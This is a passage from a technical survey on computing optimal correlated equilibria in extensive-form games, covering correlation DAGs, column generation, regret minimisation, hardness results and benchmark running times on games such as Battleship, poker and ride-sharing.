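Another reviewer called triangle-free games very special, and the meta-review of Farina and Sandholm's paper noted that they had not said how common such games are. Farina and colleagues provide some evidence in their work on two team-mates who play against a third player, where they checked the information sets of every possible team in ten versions of four games. Only the two versions of Goofspiel, one of which gives players less information about the bids, were triangle-free for every team. The other eight were versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker (a slightly larger poker game) and liar's dice.

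For a team that passes, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best coordinated strategy against the opponent. Here the opponent's moves affect the connections between the teammates' information sets just as chance moves do.

Failing the test does not necessarily mean that V is too large, because triangle-freeness is sufficient but not necessary. A small change to the signalling game shows this. Suppose the good student can still send X or Y, but the bad student can only send Y or withdraw, which ends the game. The connections are now

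professor's set for X – good student – professor's set for Y – bad student,

which is exactly the forbidden chain. Farina and Sandholm's rule would branch on both the good student's set and the professor's set for Y, and these two splits might contradict each other.

However, another order works. We first split the 1 at the good student's set, then split the resulting rows at both of the professor's sets, and add up the columns to get the top row. Next, we split the two columns for Y at the bad student's set and add up the rows to get the bad student's entries in the first column. All the equations hold, so V can again be built by a chain of splits and additions and equals Ξ.

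The example is an instance of a more general result in probability theory. *On Random Classical Marginal Problems with Applications to Quantum Information Theory* (Jha and Nechita, 2024) discusses when joint probabilities for pairs of yes-or-no variables can all come from a single distribution. Each variable is a point in a graph, and a line joins each pair whose joint probabilities are given. If the graph has no cycles, a single distribution exists whenever the given probabilities agree about each variable on its own. If the graph has a cycle, some probabilities that agree in this way do not fit any single distribution.

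This result answers the question for games in which each player moves at most once and has two moves at each information set. The variables are the contents of the envelopes, and the lines are the connections between information sets. V therefore equals Ξ exactly when the connections contain no cycle, whereas triangle-freeness also rules out chains of three connections. The result does not apply directly when players move several times, because the tables for different stages of the game must also fit together. No equally simple necessary and sufficient condition appears to be known for these games.

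The original signalling game has a cycle of four connections, but a mediator can still produce many of the tables in its V. If each move, taken on its own, has probability 1/2, four numbers in the table remain free, one for each connection. Volumes that Jha and Nechita quote from earlier work on the CHSH game imply that two thirds of these consistent tables, by volume, belong to Ξ.

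## What can be done when the constraints are not enough?

If a game is not triangle-free, the linear program over V still gives an upper bound on the best equilibrium's value, but its solution may be a table that no mediator can produce. Ξ is a polytope, so some list of linear constraints describes it exactly. But in general nobody knows what these constraints are, and Farina and colleagues note that there may be exponentially many.

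Zhang and colleagues developed two methods that find the best EFCE, EFCCE or NFCCE without listing these constraints. The correlation DAG adds variables to the linear program, which can reduce the number of constraints because a polytope with many sides can be the projection of a higher-dimensional one with few. Column generation starts with a few points of Ξ and adds others only if they could improve the solution. Both methods are exact but can take exponential time, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

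### Extra variables in the signalling game

In the signalling game, V contains an impossible table because each entry concerns only one of the student's envelopes. A variable for both of the student's envelopes together removes the problem. As before, let XY be the strategy of sending X if the student is good and Y if the student is bad. For each of the four student strategies s, let w(s) be the probability that the mediator draws s, and let w(s, accept X) be the probability that it draws s and also recommends accepting X. The constraints are

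- Σ_s w(s) = 1, with no probability negative;
- w(s, accept X) + w(s, refuse X) = w(s) for every s;
- w(s, accept Y) + w(s, refuse Y) = w(s) for every s.

Each entry of the correlation plan is a sum of these variables. For example, the entry for "good student sends X" and "accept X" is w(XX, accept X) + w(XY, accept X).

A mediator can produce any solution by first drawing a student strategy s and then drawing the professor's two replies independently given s. The impossible table no longer satisfies the constraints, because its zeros force w(s) to be zero for all four student strategies, but these probabilities must add up to one.

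The new program doesn't need a variable that combines the professor's replies to X and Y, because both players see the signal and the two replies never matter in the same play. This reduces the number of variables only a little with two signals, but greatly with 20. With 20 signals, the student has 400 strategies and the professor has 2^20, which makes about 419 million pairs. The new program needs 400 variables for the student's strategies and 40 more for each of them, or 16,400 in all.

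### The correlation DAG

The correlation DAG extends this idea to larger games. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree whose branches can meet again. The correlation DAG describes the decisions of an imaginary mediator who sees only what is common knowledge among the players and must advise every possible type of player at once.

A public state is a set of nodes at the same depth such that all players always know whether play has reached it. To find the public states, we connect two nodes at the same depth if the same information set can be reached from both, or if every player knows the same things at both. Each connected group is a public state. In the signalling game, the good and bad students' nodes form one public state, because the professor cannot tell them apart later. The two nodes after X form another, and the two nodes after Y form a third.

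A belief is the set of nodes in a public state that play could have reached, given the mediator's recommendations so far. Despite its name, it contains no probabilities. It also includes the nodes that a single deviator could have reached, each labelled with the trigger at which that player stopped obeying. From a belief, the construction continues as follows:

- The mediator chooses a prescription, which is one recommended move for every information set in the belief where a player still takes advice.
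- The moves lead to a new set of nodes. To these we add the nodes that a player could reach by disobeying the prescription.
- We sort all these nodes by public state. Each group is a new belief, from which the construction continues separately.

If different prescriptions lead to the same belief, their branches meet there.

The probabilities satisfy equations like those of the sequence form. The probability flowing into a belief is divided among the prescriptions there, and each prescription's full probability flows into every public state that may follow. A table entry is the total probability flowing into the corresponding leaf.

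Zhang and colleagues prove that the tables obtained in this way are exactly those a mediator can produce. If the mediator never randomises, it reaches at most one belief in each public state. It therefore recommends one move at each information set it encounters, which gives one strategy for each player. Conversely, any pair of strategies, one for each player, determines the mediator's prescription at every belief. Randomising over the mediator's deterministic choices therefore corresponds to randomising over pairs of strategies.

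The construction assumes that all nodes in an information set are at the same level of the tree. Adding dummy moves can ensure this as long as the information sets do not precede one another in a cycle. Unlike V, the DAG is not limited to two players.

### Information complexity

The size of the DAG depends mainly on how much private information the players can have in one public state. A private state is everything a player knows at a node from their own information sets and moves. The information complexity k is the largest number of private states, counted over all players, in any public state. Let b be the largest number of moves at a player's node and d the depth of the tree. To specify a belief and a prescription, it is enough to choose one possibility for each private state:

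| Concept | Possibilities for each private state | Size of the DAG, up to polynomial factors |
|---|---|---|
| NFCCE | One of b moves, or the recommendations rule this state out | (b + 1)^k |
| EFCCE | One of b moves, or a deviation at one of at most d − 2 earlier information sets | (b + d − 2)^k |
| EFCE | One of b moves, or a deviation at one of these sets from one of b recommendations | (bd)^k |

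The signalling game has k = 3 for any number of signals, because every public state after the root contains two private states of the student and one of the professor. With 20 signals, the DAG for the EFCE has 400 beliefs after each signal, because the mediator must track which signal it recommended to each type. A good student who is told to send signal 3 but sends signal 7 may expect a different reply than if the recommendation had been signal 5. The coarse concepts need only four beliefs per signal, because a deviator has not read the recommendation and the mediator only has to track whether it told each type to send this signal.

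The games in the NP-hardness proofs have a large k. In the game where chance picks a clause of a formula and player 2 sees it, clauses that share a variable belong to the same public state. If shared variables link all the clauses, k is larger than the number of clauses.

Battleship is more favourable. On a 3 × 2 board, k is 12 because each player's ship can be on any of six squares and the shots are public. Extra rounds make the game tree larger but don't increase k.

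Private information builds up faster in the ride-sharing game, which Zhang and colleagues designed as a test. Two drivers start at random points of a road network and collect a reward for each request they reach first, but neither gets the reward if they arrive together. They see each other only when they are at the same junction or at neighbouring ones. A platform recommends a road at each junction to maximise the drivers' total reward, but the drivers need not follow its recommendations. On one map, k rises from 15 with two steps per driver to 44 with three, because the drivers do not see each other's routes.

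Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark for correlation between players with different interests in which V was larger than Ξ.

The bounds describe the worst case, and the DAG is often much smaller. With k = 15 and only two moves per node, (b + 1)^k is more than 14 million, but the NFCCE's DAG for the smallest ride-sharing game has 10,366 edges. If all moves are public, as in poker, the construction can be modified to replace a choice among many moves with a series of yes-or-no choices, which improves the bounds to 3^k for the NFCCE and d^k for the EFCCE.

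However, the DAG can have exponential size even in two-player games without chance moves, where the program over V always has polynomial size. Zhang and colleagues left open whether one construction can achieve both guarantees.

### Semi-randomised plans

Column generation works directly with the two-player table. It combines semi-randomised correlation plans, in which one player uses a pure strategy and the other uses an independent mixed strategy. Farina and colleagues introduced these plans for two team-mates who play against a third player.

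These plans are easy to recognise among the tables in V. If every entry in the first row is 0 or 1, player 2 has a pure strategy q. By the same reasoning as for tables of zeros and ones, z(σ,τ) = z(σ,∅) if q contains τ, and zero otherwise. The table is therefore player 1's realisation plan, copied into the columns that belong to q. The mediator can produce it by drawing player 1's strategy and always recommending q to player 2.

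Every vertex of Ξ is a pair of pure strategies, which is a special case of a semi-randomised plan, so Ξ consists of exactly the weighted averages of semi-randomised plans. To optimise a linear function over Ξ exactly, we can therefore keep the constraints of V and require the first row to consist of zeros and ones. This gives a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs are NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers can often solve large ones, and this one needs whole numbers only for one player's sequences.

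### Column generation

An equilibrium may be an average of many plans, and there are far too many possible plans to list. Column generation instead starts with a small set of plans and alternates between two programs.

The master program is a linear program that finds the best equilibrium the current stock allows, subject to the usual incentive constraints. Its dual variables give each entry of the table a value that combines the entry's contribution to the objective with its effect on the incentive constraints.

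The pricing problem is then to find the plan in Ξ with the highest total value. If this plan would improve the solution, the algorithm adds it to the stock and solves the master program again. Otherwise, the current equilibrium is optimal. The players' incentives enter the pricing problem only through the values, so the problem amounts to coordinating two strategies for a common payoff, the same task that made the game with clauses NP-hard.

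At first, the stock may not allow any equilibrium. In that case, the algorithm minimises the largest gain from a deviation until that gain is no longer positive. Every later solution is an equilibrium. If the computation has to stop early, the value of the latest equilibrium is a lower bound on the best equilibrium value, and the program over V can provide an upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues save time by first solving the pricing problem over V, without requiring the variables to be whole numbers. If the solution is a semi-randomised plan, it is already optimal over Ξ, so they don't need to solve the mixed-integer program.

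In the method of Farina and colleagues, the same player always has the pure strategy, and the master program can only mix the plans it has stored. The two-sided version of Zhang and colleagues can reuse each plan more flexibly, by keeping one player's realisation plan from a stored table and choosing a new one for the other player. One factor in each product x(σ)·y(τ) is then a known number, so the master program remains linear.

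The game of Chicken, where C means yielding and D means driving on, shows how much this can help. Suppose the stock contains only the plan that recommends C or D to each player independently with probability 1/2. This plan is not an equilibrium, because a player told to play D expects (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from obeying and (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from switching to C.

The two-sided master program can use it in two ways, each with probability 1/2:

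- Player 1 plays C while player 2 tosses the coin.
- Player 2 plays C while player 1 tosses the coin.

The average recommends (C,C) with probability 1/2 and each of (C,D) and (D,C) with probability 1/4. This is the correlated equilibrium of Chicken with the highest total payoff, 10.5, and the algorithm finds it without adding a plan. A master program that could only mix stored plans would need at least two more plans.

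### Running times

Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with the program over V and with one-sided column generation, which they adapted from team games. Each run had four processor threads, 64 GB of memory and a limit of six hours. The times for the best EFCE include the following:

| Game | k | Relevant pairs | Program over V | One-sided generation | Two-sided generation | Correlation DAG |
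|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, 2 × 2 squares, two rounds | 8 | 11,049 | 0.28 s | 36 min 46 s | 2 min 1 s | 0.17 s |
| Smuggler and sheriff, small | 12 | 95,768 | 6.45 s | Over 6 h | Over 6 h | 2.46 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 squares, three rounds | 12 | 3.9 million | Out of memory | Over 6 h | Out of memory | 1 min 55 s |
| Battleship, 3 × 2 squares, four rounds | 12 | 26 million | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory | 57 min 12 s |
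| Ride-sharing, map 2, two steps | 15 | 701 | Not exact | 0.56 s | 0.41 s | 0.16 s |
| Ride-sharing, map 1, three steps | 40 | 15,063 | Not exact | Over 6 h | 12 min 31 s | Out of memory |
| Ride-sharing, map 2, three steps | 44 | 13,277 | Not exact | Over 6 h | 6 min 35 s | Out of memory |

The number of relevant pairs is a poor predictor of which method will succeed. The DAG solved a Battleship game with 26 million pairs but failed on ride-sharing games with about 15,000, because the ride-sharing games' information complexity, k, was more than three times as high. Since k is easy to compute beforehand, a user can choose the method based on it.

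Whether the program over V can solve the largest Battleship game depends on the machine. Zhang and colleagues describe the game as previously infeasible, but Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm had already solved one of the same size with that program on their larger machine. The DAG needed about a third of the time and at most an eighth of the memory.

Column generation was slow on Battleship and the smuggler's game, where V equals Ξ and the program over V is exact. It is mainly useful in games such as the larger ride-sharing ones, where V is not exact and the DAG is too large. With three steps on map 2, the best total reward was 10.791 for the EFCE, 10.820 for the EFCCE and 10.961 for the NFCCE, so a platform that could make drivers commit to its advice in advance would increase the total reward by less than two percent.

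The DAG also made it possible to compare the concepts in three-player games. In a small version of Leduc poker, the best expected payoff for player 1 was 0.887 in an EFCE, 0.984 in an EFCCE and 1.079 in an NFCCE. Computing the EFCE took one minute. But the DAG can grow quickly. In three-player Kuhn poker, adding a fifth card raises k from 12 to 15, since each player can hold one more card. This made the EFCE's DAG almost 16 times larger and increased the running time from 0.87 to 80 seconds.

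### Why depth appears in the bound

With two moves per node, the bound for the NFCCE is 3^k times a polynomial. This makes the algorithm fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in k, meaning that its running time is at most some function of k times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on k. The EFCE's bound of (2d)^k does not have this form, because the depth d can grow with the game and is raised to the power k.

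Zhang and colleagues prove that no FPT algorithm can optimise every linear function over the tables for the EFCE or EFCCE, unless the widely held conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is false. The conjecture is equivalent to saying that no FPT algorithm can decide whether a graph has a clique of size k, which is a set of k vertices that are all joined to one another. Checking every set of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes time of order n^k, up to factors that depend on k.

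The proof turns the graph into a game:

- Chance draws a number from 1 to k and shows it only to player 1.
- Player 1 goes through the vertices in order and can exit at any of them, which ends the game. Exiting at a vertex amounts to naming it.
- If player 1 never exits, chance draws another number from 1 to k for player 2, who names a vertex in the same way.

No player ever has more than two moves, and the information complexity is 2k. If player 1 obeys advice to exit, player 2 never moves. But player 1 might ignore that advice and continue, so the table for the EFCE must contain the joint probability of the two recommended vertices. The table for the EFCCE gives this probability as a difference between two entries. In the NFCCE, the deviator never learns the recommended vertex, so no such entries are needed and the proof does not apply.

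Each pair of recommended vertices scores 1 if the players have the same number and the vertices are equal, or if the numbers differ and the vertices are joined. All other pairs score 0. The average score over all pairs of numbers is linear in the table, so some pair of pure strategies maximises it. A pure strategy assigns one vertex to each number. The average can therefore reach 1 only if both players have the same list of k vertices and every two of these vertices are joined, which means the graph has a clique of size k.

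Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns optimisation over the polytope of correlation plans, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds the best equilibrium without solving that problem. The score in the proof also depends on what happens after a deviation, whereas a total payoff depends only on the leaves players reach when they follow their recommendations. But every method they know of works with the polytope, so the lower bound applies to them all.

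### The assumption after October 2026

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues could support FPT ≠ W[1] by noting that it follows from the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis states that, for some c > 0, deciding whether a formula with n variables and at most three literals per clause is satisfiable takes at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n).

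The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis removes an argument for FPT ≠ W[1]. An FPT algorithm for cliques would have disproved the hypothesis, which used to be a reason to doubt that such an algorithm existed. FPT ≠ W[1] may still be true, however. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) stresses that statements that follow from a false hypothesis can be true. The NP-hardness results for optimal equilibria never depended on the hypothesis, since they assume only P ≠ NP.

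Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover many lower bounds that had rested on the exponential time hypothesis. The refutation of that hypothesis implies that M[1], a class of problems within W[1], is FPT, but no such result is known for W[1] itself.

A different hypothesis now offers some support. Suppose the vertices of a graph form a grid with k rows and k columns, and we want a clique with one vertex from each row. Checking all k^k choices takes 2^O(k log k) steps. Szeider hypothesized that no algorithm solves this problem in 2^o(k log k) steps, and the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to do so. Molter notes that this hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1] and rules out finding cliques of size k in time f(k)·n^o(k).

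Combined with the game above, the stronger conclusion would mean that no algorithm can optimise over the EFCE's tables in time f(k) · n^o(k), where n is the size of the game. The exponent k in the correlation DAG's bound would then be the best possible, up to a constant factor.

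## How are equilibria computed when the linear program is too large?

When V equals Ξ, the linear program for the best EFCE has polynomial size, but it can still be too large to solve in practice. Farina and Sandholm had this problem with five-card Goofspiel, whose correlation plan has 36 million entries. The plan takes about 0.3 GB to store, but Gurobi needed about 200 GB to solve the program because its barrier method repeatedly solves very large systems of linear equations. With 30 threads, it spent 90 minutes on preparation and more than 20 minutes on each iteration.

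One experiment compared the barrier method with regret minimisation, which takes many steps that need little computation and never solves a linear system. Each regret-minimisation step took about 6 seconds on a single thread, and memory use stayed below 2 GB. Regret minimisation could therefore complete about 900 steps before the barrier method began its first. It was closer to a solution for most of the run, although the barrier method converged rapidly once it started. The test set no objective to maximise, so it measured how fast each method finds any EFCE, not the best one.

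### The mediator against a deviator

The faster methods treat the search for an equilibrium as a zero-sum game, a formulation that *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* introduced. The mediator picks a correlation plan z, and an imaginary deviator picks the most profitable way to disobey it.

Suppose the deviator acts for player 1, with the trigger σ = σ_h c and a plan y for the moves from h onwards. The gain from deviating is

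Σ_ℓ a_ℓ·z(σ, τ_ℓ)·y_ℓ − u(σ),

where the sum runs over the leaves beyond h, as in the earlier incentive constraint. The plan z is an EFCE if this gain is never positive for any trigger and plan of either player. The mediator therefore wants to minimise the largest gain.

Choosing one trigger from a list is not a linear problem, so we let the deviator randomise. Each trigger σ gets a weight λ(σ), and the weights add up to 1. The deviator also scales the plan for each trigger by its weight, which gives w_σ = λ(σ)·y. The problem becomes

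minimise over z, maximise over λ and w: Σ_σ [Σ_ℓ a_ℓ·z(σ, τ_ℓ)·w_σ(ℓ) − λ(σ)·u(σ)],

with the outer sum over both players' triggers and each player's own payoffs in the terms for that player. This is a bilinear saddle-point problem, with z and the pair (λ, w) in the roles that x and y play in the expected payoff xᵀAy of an ordinary zero-sum game.

The value of this game is always 0, because the mediator can choose an EFCE, which leaves the deviator no positive gain, and the deviator can always get 0 by choosing a trigger that is a player's last move and then making the recommended move.

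To look for an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least t, we give the deviator one more option, which pays t minus the total. In Chicken, where the best total is 10.5, setting t = 11 raises the value of the game to 0.2. The mediator's best plan is then to recommend (C,C) with probability 3/5 and each of (C,D) and (D,C) with probability 1/5. Under this plan, each player can gain 0.2 by switching from C to D, and the total is 10.8, which is 0.2 below t. Since the value is positive, no equilibrium has a total of 11. With t = 10.5, the value is 0. An algorithm can find the best total by binary search on t.

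### Following the gradient

The simplest algorithm for this problem is subgradient descent. For a given z, backward induction finds the most profitable deviation. The algorithm then changes z in the direction that makes this deviation less profitable.

Suppose the mediator in Chicken always recommends (C,C). Player 1's gain from switching to D is z(C,C) − 2·z(C,D), which is 1. A step of size 0.1 lowers z(C,C) to 0.9 and raises z(C,D) to 0.2. But the four joint probabilities now add up to 1.1, so z is no longer a correlation plan.

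Moving to the nearest point of V after every step is very slow in a large game, so *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* instead adapts a 2013 method of Wang and Bertsekas. V is the intersection of three simpler sets, defined by the row equations, the column equations and the requirement that no entry is negative. Moving to the nearest point of any one of these sets is easy, so the algorithm does this for one set at a time, in rotation.

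Each correction can partly undo another. In the example, restoring the sum to 1 means subtracting 0.025 from each of the four probabilities, which makes two of them negative. Setting those two to zero raises the sum to 1.05. Wang and Bertsekas proved that the procedure converges, but no bound on how fast was known. The procedure can also maximise concave objectives that a linear program cannot handle directly, such as ones that reward a more equal division of the payoffs.

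### Battleship and the smuggler

The two games used to test these solvers also come from *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*. They have no chance moves and can be made larger by changing a few numbers.

Battleship can have larger boards, more rounds of shooting and several ships of different sizes and values. A player loses γ times the value of each of their own ships that sinks. In the earlier example with three squares, γ is 2 and independent players place their ships and shoot at random, so player 1 wins with probability 5/9 and player 2 with probability 1/3.

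In the best EFCE, the mediator tells player 1 to aim their first shot at the other ship with probability only 2/27, and tells player 2 to also miss with their first shot. As γ grows, the probability that both ships survive rises towards 1/3, and player 1's advantage from shooting first disappears.

In the bargaining game between the smuggler and the sheriff, the payoffs depend on the cargo and the sheriff's response to the last offer. If the sheriff accepts a bribe of b, the smuggler gets 5 per item minus b, and the sheriff gets b. If the sheriff inspects the cargo, the smuggler pays a fine of 1 per item, or receives 1 if there is nothing illegal. With possible bribes of 0, 1 and 2, the best EFCEs have these payoffs, with the smuggler's first:

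| Maximum number of items | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 2.28, 1.26 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| 10 | 1.76, 0.93 | 7.26, 1.82 | 8, 2 |

With one round, a smuggler who can carry more items gets a lower payoff. The payoffs of 8 and 2 arise when the smuggler loads two items and pays a bribe of 2. The sheriff would also get 2 by inspecting two items, so has no reason to refuse the bribe. The sheriff would gain more by inspecting three items, so the arrangement works only if the sheriff can be confident that there are two.

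With extra rounds, the password provides this confidence. Suppose the smuggler loads n items instead of two and has to guess one of three passwords. The smuggler gains 5n − 2 if the guess is right, which has probability 1/3, and loses n otherwise. The average is n − 2/3. For five items this is about 4.3, well below the 8 from obeying, but for ten items it is about 9.3, so one password is not enough. A third round raises the number of possible passwords to nine, and a smuggler with ten items who guesses then loses about 3.6 on average.

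The subgradient method satisfied every constraint to within 0.001 in 52 seconds on a Battleship game with 3 × 2 squares, three rounds and 3.9 million relevant pairs. Gurobi took 3 minutes and 24 seconds, but it was faster than the subgradient method when the tolerance was stricter. Neither could solve a version with a longer ship, four rounds and 111 million relevant pairs. Gurobi ran out of memory on a machine with 500 GB, and the subgradient method needed about an hour for each iteration.

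### Regret minimisation

A regret minimiser is an algorithm that makes a decision in every round and is then given the loss that each possible decision would have caused. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single decision in hindsight. The regret of a good regret minimiser grows more slowly than T.

If the mediator and the deviator each use a regret minimiser against the other, the averages of their decisions approach a solution of the saddle-point problem. After T rounds, the error is at most the sum of their regrets divided by T. Regret typically grows like √T, so this bound shrinks like 1/√T, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The mediator and the deviator are both parts of the algorithm, and the game's players do not learn anything.

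Regret matching is a standard method for choosing among a few options. For each option, it keeps a running total of how much better that option would have done than the algorithm's own decisions. In the next round, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring options with negative totals. Farina and colleagues use a variant called regret-matching-plus, which resets negative totals to zero.

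A correlation plan involves many choices that have to fit together. However, a chain of scaled extensions builds the whole table by splitting entries and adding them up. Farina and colleagues place a small regret minimiser at every split. The additions need none because they leave nothing to choose. Each round has three stages:

1. Working from the start of the chain, each small minimiser proposes how to split its entry, and these proposals fill in the table.
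2. The deviator's choice assigns a loss to every entry of the table.
3. Working backwards, the algorithm passes the losses to the small minimisers. The loss of a sum goes to each of the entries in it. At a split, the minimiser sees the losses of the new entries, and their average under its current proposal goes to the entry that it split.

We can follow one round in the earlier coin game, where only player 1 sees whether the coin lands heads or tails. The table had z(∅,l) = 3/4 and z(∅,r) = 1/4. After heads, player 1 was recommended L with probability 2/3 if player 2 was recommended l, and with probability 1 if player 2 was recommended r. Suppose the deviator's choice puts a loss of 1 on the first-column entry in the row "heads, L", a loss of 2 on that row's entry in column l, and no loss on any other entry.

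The first-column entry is the sum of the other two in its row, so its loss of 1 is added to both of theirs. The entry in column l now has a loss of 3, and the one in column r has a loss of 1. The minimiser for heads in column l proposed L with probability 2/3, so it sends an average loss of 2 to player 2's minimiser as the loss for l. The minimiser for heads in column r sends a loss of 1 for r. Player 2's minimiser proposed l with probability 3/4 and r with probability 1/4, so its average loss is (3/4)·2 + (1/4)·1 = 1.75, which is also the loss of the whole table. If these are the first losses, all three minimisers switch entirely to the option with the lower loss in the next round, which is R for both heads minimisers and r for player 2's.

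The procedure works because a scaled extension separates the two decisions. If the loss of a pair (x, s(x)·y) is ℓ_x·x + s(x)·(ℓ_y·y), then the best y is the same for every x, since s(x) is never negative. The regrets satisfy

R ≤ R_X + s*·R_Y,

where s* is the largest possible value of s(x). No entry of the table exceeds 1, so the regret of the whole table is at most the sum of the small minimisers' regrets. For a single player's realisation plans, the same construction with regret matching is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind several champion poker programs.

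Each round takes time proportional to the number of relevant pairs. The method has no step size to tune, and every table it produces is in V, so these tables can violate only the incentive constraints. The subgradient method has neither advantage.

Farina and colleagues compared the three solvers on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Gurobi could solve only the Battleship game with 3.9 million relevant pairs. After a slow start, it converged faster than regret minimisation on that game. The subgradient method, with a well-chosen step size, also solved the game with 26 million pairs. Only regret minimisation could handle all three games, including the one with 111 million pairs. For that game, it took 40 seconds to find the chain of splits and additions and used at most 2 GB of memory.

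### Solving only the part of the game that play reaches

Regret minimisation still has to store the whole correlation plan. Ling and Fang avoid this by computing recommendations during play. The mediator starts with a blueprint, which is a rough plan for the whole game. For example, if the players draw their moves independently in the blueprint, the mediator can calculate any entry of the correlation plan from two realisation plans. When play enters a subgame, the mediator computes a better plan for that subgame alone and uses it from then on. A subgame here is a part of the tree that includes everything below each of its nodes and never splits an information set.

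In two-player games without chance moves, the table can also be split by subgame. No path passes through two disjoint subgames, so no relevant pair combines moves from both. The mediator can therefore recompute the entries for one subgame without changing those for earlier moves or other subgames, and all the row and column equations still hold.

The incentives are harder to separate because players look ahead. In the earlier game, where player 1 chooses Out for a payoff of 5 or In to play Chicken, suppose the blueprint recommends In, followed by (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C) with probability 1/3 each. Player 1 expects 5 from In and is willing to obey. If the mediator instead solved only the part after In, and wanted to help player 2, it would recommend C to player 1 and D to player 2, which is an equilibrium of Chicken with payoffs 2 and 7. But player 1 would foresee getting 2 and choose Out for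 5.

Ling and Fang call a new plan safe if it is no more exploitable than the blueprint at any trigger. Their linear program ensures this by bounding expected payoffs at the first information sets of each subgame, from below for a player who has obeyed so far and from above for a player who has already deviated. If the blueprint makes obeying strictly better than deviating at some trigger, the mediator can give up some of this advantage. The method splits the advantage equally between the two kinds of bounds, then divides each half among the information sets and moves that follow. The mediator can then solve one subgame without working out what it would do in the others. The blueprint satisfies all the bounds, so the program always has a solution.

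In the example, player 1 has no advantage to give up, so the new plan must still give player 1 at least 5 after In. The mediator can then secure at most 70/13, or about 5.4, for player 2. If the mediator instead maximises the players' total payoff, it reaches 10.5, the same as the linear program for the full game.

Ling and Fang tested the method on Battleship with six squares and three rounds, using random play, which is already an EFCE in this game, as the blueprint. Solving the 36 subgames that follow the opening shots increased the expected total payoff by 0.167, and each subgame took no more than 10 seconds to solve. With three squares and two rounds, the payoff did not improve. A version based on regret minimisation ran on a game several times larger than the one with 111 million relevant pairs, at less than half a second per iteration.

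### The best equilibrium as a single zero-sum game

Binary search has to solve a new zero-sum game for every target t. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, found that one game can be enough. Their method removes the incentive constraints and charges the mediator for violating them, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. The mediator maximises

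W(z) − λ·(the sum of each player's largest gain from deviating),

where W is the objective and λ is the price of a violation.

If λ is too low, the mediator does better by accepting the penalty than by choosing an equilibrium. In Chicken, always recommending (C,C) gives a total payoff of 12 but lets each player gain 1 by deviating, so the mediator's score is 12 − 2λ. The best equilibrium has a score of 10.5 and no penalty, so the mediator chooses it only if λ is above 3/4. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game has such a threshold, above which the relaxed problem has exactly the same solutions as the original.

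For a fixed λ, the relaxed problem is a zero-sum game tree. Chance moves first. With probability 1/2, nobody can deviate; otherwise, chance picks one of the n players uniformly at random, and only that player can deviate. The mediator does not learn the result. If nobody can deviate, the mediator receives 2W plus 2λ times the sum of the players' payoffs. If player i can deviate, the mediator receives −2λn times player i's payoff. The mediator's expected payoff is the score above.

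Algorithms for zero-sum games can now find the best equilibrium in games with chance moves and any number of players. With standard regret minimisers, the error after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Optimistic regret minimisers, which use the latest loss to predict the next, improve this to T^(−1/2). Besides the average over all rounds, the mediator's strategy in the last round can also converge, at a rate of T^(−1/4). Finding the best equilibrium is still NP-hard, and for the EFCE a single round can take time exponential in the amount of private information.

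Zhang and colleagues compared the method with a linear program on 23 games, allowing one hour for each and an error of 1 percent of the payoff range. For the EFCE, the linear program solved 14 games and the learning method 18. Some of the times were:

| Game | Nodes in the tree | Linear program | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1,501 | 57 s | 0.55 s |
| Leduc poker | 12,688 | 21 min 25 s | 6.84 s |
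| Battleship | 254,239 | 3 min 40 s | 45 s |
| Smuggler and sheriff | 712,552 | Over 1 h | 3 min 34 s |
| Simplified bridge | 910,737 | Over 1 h | 13 s |
| Ride-sharing | 6,238 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the learning method, because its times are the fastest from several settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. A user who did not know the best setting would have to search for it. Both methods failed on the small ride-sharing game, which belongs to the family of games where column generation had been most useful.

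Binary search was slightly slower in these tests but has an advantage when the solver is imprecise. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs in its zero-sum games stay between −2 and 2. By contrast, a large multiplier λ scales up every payoff, so the solver has to be more accurate by the same factor.

When Zhang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn approximate strategies, to design auctions, binary search worked but the single game with a fixed price did not. The auctions are communication equilibria, since the bidders report their valuations to the mediator. In an auction with two bidders, four rounds and a budget of 1 for each bidder, the learned rules raised about 1.1 in revenue, while no second-price auction raised more than 1. Zhang and colleagues caution that these numbers may not be exact, because the neural networks find only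 approximate best responses.

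## Is it easier to find some equilibrium than the best one?

Finding some EFCE is much easier than finding the best one. Finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in two-player games with chance moves and in games with three players, but an algorithm by Huang and von Stengel finds some EFCE in polynomial time in any game tree with perfect recall. For the NFCE, where players read their whole strategies before play, nobody has found such an algorithm or ruled one out, even for two players.

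### A linear program with no solution

*Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) considers games with many players who each have few strategies. With 30 players and two strategies each, the distribution μ has more than a billion entries, one for each profile (a choice of one strategy for every player). But there are only 60 incentive constraints, because each player has two possible deviations.

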